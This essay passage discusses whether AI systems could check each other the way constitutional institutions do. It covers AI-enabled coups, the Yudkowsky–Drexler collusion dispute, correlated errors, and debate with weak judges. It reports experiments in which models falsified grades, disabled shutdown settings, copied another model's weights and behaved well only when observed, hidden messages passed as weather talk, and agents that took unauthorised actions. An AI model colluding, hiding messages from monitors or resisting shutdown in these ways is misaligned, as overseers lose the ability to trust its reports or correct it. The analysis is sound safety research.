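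This makes South Korea look like the exception and suggests that starting with the court was a sound tactic for Fidesz. But the finding about courts is only a correlation, and strong courts may partly be a sign that politicians already accept limits. Breakdown also doesn't have to be permanent. The V-Dem project, whose data the study used, had stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy by 2018, eight years before voters removed Orbán.

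### When a ruler no longer needs people

Weingast's ruler has to care what the groups do because the ruler needs the support of at least one of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove that need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems much more capable than those of 2025 could do these jobs, and developers made them loyal to one person, a coup would need almost no human supporters. Afterwards, the ruler could also use AI to replace anyone who went on strike.

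The paper describes several ways this could happen. A president, as lawful commander-in-chief, could insist that military robots obey presidential orders. Developers rushing to match a rival country might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the later systems they help build. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

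The night in Seoul supports the authors' concern about soldiers. Yoon had the formal authority to command the army, but he lacked people willing to carry out the worst orders quickly. The officers who helped to stop him asked what a flight was for, halted short of a bridge or failed to pass on an order, and few openly mutinied. Developers are unlikely to build such half-hearted obedience into a machine on purpose. Soldiers also decide separately, whereas thousands of robots running the same model might all obey.

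The AI systems might also all refuse, and a well-designed system could refuse orders that a person would be too afraid to refuse. South Korea's police chief, Cho Ji-ho, who is on trial with Yoon, told the appeal court that he deeply regretted not opposing the orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want armies to buy from several providers, so that no one person directs enough AI systems to seize power. They admit that it is hard to specify when a system should refuse, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a clever leader can prepare arguments for the AI as well as for the public.

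Karnofsky's AI critics would help with only part of this. They could look for secret loyalties, but in an open coup the AI systems are doing what their commander wants, and a critic that reports only to the commander can't warn anyone who would stop the coup. Karnofsky's law-abiding majority would matter more here, provided its members control enough AI systems of their own.

### Flint's objection

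Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, used the record of human institutions against Karnofsky's August 2022 essay about Magma. In *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, Flint (2022) argued that the essay's main tools are old. People already try to read each other's motives, which corresponds to decoding an AI system's internal workings. They limit what employees may do, which corresponds to limited AI. They also set up review boards and separate departments so that no individual can dominate, which corresponds to AI checks and balances. Flint thinks all human institutions combined have still raised existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, year by year. He compares humanity to people on a sinking ship whose holes keep growing. If they took on new and highly intelligent passengers, it would be strange to organise them in the way that had already failed.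 Flint likes the idea of building a trustworthy whole from untrustworthy parts, but he first wants a theory of what makes a system trustworthy.

One commenter replied that developers can combine these methods with AI training, which has no equivalent for human employees. The commenter also argued that it is unfair to judge a purpose-built arrangement by the record of human organisations, because most of them never had broad human flourishing as their purpose and had to fit into the systems they inherited.

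The first reply is partly convincing. A company can copy an AI system, put the copies through thousands of staged temptations and retrain the ones that fail, and no government can do that to its judges. But this helps only if the training changes the systems' goals and not just how they behave in tests, which is the problem Karnofsky started with. The second reply works less well for constitutions. Hungary created its Constitutional Court in 1989 to restrain those in power, and a party later took control of it within about three years of gaining enough votes.

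The two cases cannot settle Flint's main claim, because stopping a coup is very different from lowering the risk of extinction. Flint counts an institution as trustworthy only if it does not risk destroying all life, and neither parliament faced that test. His inference from the record also seems too quick. More powerful technology could raise existential risk even while institutions kept that risk lower than it would otherwise have been. South Korea shows that a system can behave better than many of its members, including a president who sent troops into parliament and a party that at first refused to impeach him.

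Flint has a stronger case in asking for a theory. Weingast's model is a partial theory of human politics, and it helps explain why the same kind of court could fail in Budapest and succeed in Seoul. But it assumes a ruler who needs other people's support, and groups who would suffer if they lost their rights. Karnofsky had no comparable account of when AI critics with unknown aims would report each other.

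## Would AI systems check each other? The collusion dispute and the experiments

In 2022 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published *Gaming the Future*, a book with an openly constitutional version of Karnofsky's hope. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, describes a motive for AI systems to restrain each other. It argues that a system that is only one small player among many needs the others to get what it wants, and so has an interest in upholding the rules they all live under.

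The book treats large institutions as an early kind of superintelligence, since they can do more than any one person and may not share citizens' aims. On this reading, Madison faced an alignment problem. The Constitution gave each official as little power as the job allowed and set institutions against each other, rather than relying on an institution with the right goals. This design sacrificed speed to avoid tyranny. The book argues that AI systems should join a similar framework of voluntary cooperation, and warns against the alternative, a single AI system that dominates the world. Even a credible rumour of such a system could start a war, because a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to strike first.

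Peter McCluskey, a blogger who responded to the book, doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems might restrain each other and still act towards humans as one unchecked government. He compares humans to cats, which get people to feed them and often to provide medical care, but have no say when people agree among themselves to spay them. Requiring all dealings to be voluntary would not settle much, because somebody has to decide what counts as voluntary. If waste heat from a growing population of AI systems warms the planet, for example, the systems may not regard that as something they are doing to humans. The worry has a precedent in the constitution praised in the book, under which offices restrained each other for decades without protecting enslaved people.

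McCluskey also points out that American checks depend on politicians' limited ability to collude. AI systems might read each other's code, work out what each could win in a conflict, and adopt a shared goal that gives each at least that much. He expects systems of roughly human ability to take some time to develop this ability, because evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other minds, while AI developers will probably put less weight on that skill.

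### Yudkowsky's bargain

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that much smarter systems would find such a bargain and that humans could not join it. Points 34 and 35 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, concern plans to set AI systems against each other. In one example, an AI system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants a universe full of staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could hide in its design a new AI system that would divide the universe between them. Only the checker is clever enough to notice the offer, so it approves the design, without the two systems ever exchanging a message outside their official work.

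Humans stay outside the bargain because joining it requires predicting what the other parties will do in return. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems could model each other's reasoning well enough to do this, but humans could not. If humans could, he adds, they would not need rival AI systems, because they could negotiate with a single one or build one they knew would cooperate.

In a later online exchange between Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, a commenter argued that AI systems need little in common to collude, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reasoning. Suppose two systems each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome, including shutdown, at 0. Each can expect 0.5 if they get rid of humans and toss a coin for control, but 0 if they stay divided and humans eventually shut both down. The coin toss is no better than shutdown only if each system dislikes the other's victory as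 much as it values its own, so that the loser gets −1 and the toss is worth 0 on average. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build two systems with exactly opposed goals using current methods.

This leaves out what an informer might gain. Another commenter objected that humans would switch off the deceivers and keep any system that told the truth. To put the objection in the same terms, suppose $n$ systems plan to draw lots for control, the plot succeeds with probability $s$, and humans can offer an informer something worth $r$. Informing then pays when

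$$r > \frac{s}{n}.$$

With twenty systems and even odds of success, the reward has to be worth only 0.025. But a system with vast ambitions may value anything humans can offer at much less than that, and may not trust them to keep their promise.

Yudkowsky sees "a certain hubris" in expecting to hold twenty much smarter entities in a situation that all of them would like to escape. His objection is a good reason to distrust any particular scheme, but it leaves open how the systems would coordinate if developers restricted what they know and whom they can reach. Drexler's answer starts from those restrictions.

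### Drexler's conditions

Drexler, an engineer whose early work was on nanotechnology, argues that developers can withhold the conditions AI systems need to collude. He made the case in section 20 of "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019) and returned to it in "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022). Each system he has in mind has a limited job, such as answering questions, proposing designs or criticising other systems' answers, but may be superhuman at it.

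| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few need to take part | Many need to take part |
| Defectors | The plan survives a few | One can ruin the plan |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and aims | Histories differ and some aims conflict |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few controlled channels |
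| Decisions | Systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | All know these circumstances and know that the others do | Systems lack this knowledge |

Drexler thinks ordinary good engineering already favours the right-hand column. A developer who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism. Freezing a model and giving it one problem at a time makes its results stable and prevents it from remembering a favour or building a reputation. A system given only the information its task requires may not be told which other systems exist. To collude in the paperclip example, the checker would have to notice the hidden offer, trust it, and expect every other checker to accept a similar one.

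Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof that collusion is inevitable, and he accepts that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. He also finds it plausible that relatively weak AI systems would fail to cooperate, but he asks how people would use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replies that "weak" systems could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, and could help people build strong physical defences before a hostile system appears.

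Yudkowsky thinks it is dangerous even to try to have AI systems check each other, because systems that try to catch each other lying have to think about deception. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He expects that approach to fail too.

Drexler grants that some sets of systems would collude. Copies of a model will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so he would often count them as a single source. He claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion. That would refute anyone who says that none can, but a developer also needs to know whether a particular group of critics is colluding. One commenter raised this problem, noting that nobody knows how to stop copies from cooperating, that models on the internet are hard to isolate, and that language models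 learn from much the same text.

McCluskey thinks Drexler's precautions are practical, but that typical developers will not take them unless many people worry about collusion. He gives a 50% chance that the precautions would provide enough time to find a more stable solution with advice from superintelligent AI.

Restricting communication may be especially hard because a message can look harmless to the people monitoring it and still carry a secret. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft. It was told not to disclose the information but was free to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. A human reader would probably have missed the meaning, but a second AI system worked it out and changed its investment advice.

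### Ten critics

Critics that never collude may still fail together, and six flaw-finders that all decide alike are no better than one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten critics examine a dangerous plan and each has a 20% chance of reporting the danger. The chance that at least one reports it is about 89% if they act independently, but only 20% if they all behave alike.

Many real groups would fall somewhere in between. Suppose all ten critics share a blind spot that contains half of all dangers, and each critic reports the other dangers with probability 0.4. Each still catches 20% of dangers overall, but the group now catches only about 50%, and adding more critics with the same blind spot would hardly help.

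Making critics more independent also increases false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of safe plans, ten independent critics raise at least one false alarm on 40% of them. If only one plan in a hundred is dangerous, about 98% of the plans that draw an objection are safe, and a human has to separate them from the dangerous ones, which is Karnofsky's problem of adjudication again. Acting only when at least two critics object would cut false alarms to 9% of safe plans, but the group would then catch 62% of dangers instead of 89%.

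### Shared mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would probably arise even between models with nothing in common.

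Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models built on the same architecture. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so a developer who buys critics from several suppliers may find them less independent than expected.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles the ten-critic example. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. This gap overstates the models' shared errors, because some applicants really were a poor fit and some firms would have picked the same model, but the twenty rankings were still worth far fewer than twenty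 independent ones.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions should agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.47. (The researchers used the probability each model gave to every option, not just its top answer.) They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made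 more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Shared mistakes could explain this without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that answer correct.

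These results are correlations based on exam-style questions. Finding a flaw in a plan may be easier than producing a good plan, so critics could do better than their exam mistakes suggest. But the trend is unhelpful, because people will depend most on AI critics when the systems are too capable for humans to check.

Developers might try to make critics differ from one another by varying their training. But giving every critic the same broad mix of tasks may not achieve this, because each may learn whatever works across most of the tasks, such as seeking reward.

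The critics would then have different assignments but the same underlying motive. Training each one on a different and narrower set of tasks might keep them more distinct, though perhaps it would also make them less capable. A shared motive would not always lead to collusion, since critics that each seek their own reward may readily report each other to get it.

### Weaker judges

When critics disagree, the judge may be less capable than any of them. Researchers study this problem through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. A program checked the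 debaters' quotations against the story, so the judge could rely on some of the evidence without trusting either side.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (2024). Debate again beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. Those tasks are closer to the disputes Karnofsky worries about, in which the judge may see all the evidence but still be unable to follow the argument.

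Experiments with human judges may also make the methods they test look better than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple ways of helping people evaluate AI answers had appeared to succeed. It found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so the methods may not keep working.

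### Critics that protect a colleague

A critic may also find a fault and hide it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, would do this to save another AI system from shutdown. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another system's work and had information that a low grade would lead to that system's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server that held the other system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model also had company records or a stored memory of how well the two had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

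All eight models sometimes protected the other system without being told to. They introduced errors into their reports, changed a setting to disable the shutdown, or copied the weights to another server. Some behaved honestly only when they thought humans were watching. Protection rates reached 99% in the most extreme case and were higher when the two systems had cooperated well, but models sometimes protected even uncooperative systems.

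Dawn Song, who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned about the relationship from documents they read during the task. The article also mentions Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier findings of self-preservation came largely from the wording of the prompts, which is a good reason to want a replication.

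The replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios across five models, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini, possibly because Google had changed the model. More reasoning made Gemini more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. A developer therefore can't assume a critic that passed a test will behave the same way after an update or with different settings.

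The replication also replaced the AI system under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the critics protected humans about as much as they protected AI systems. This looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among machines, and it is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's bargain, in which systems cooperate because they expect to gain. Leniency is still a serious problem for AI checks and balances, because it can produce the same false reports as a conspiracy.

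But leniency may be easier to fix. Developers could follow Drexler's advice to restrict information and hide from a critic whose work it is grading and what will happen after a low grade. This would be harder to do when the critic has to investigate another system at length, since it may recognise that system.

Training may change the kind of misbehaviour without removing it. The replication followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training, and the model's total rate of misbehaviour barely changed. It copied weights less often but more often behaved well only when observed. That is worse for a supervisor, because a critic that behaves well whenever it is watched leaves no trace, unlike a copied file.

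The replication also cites a recent incident outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built their own message board, the kind of communication channel that Drexler's designs would block, and took unauthorised actions to help each other.
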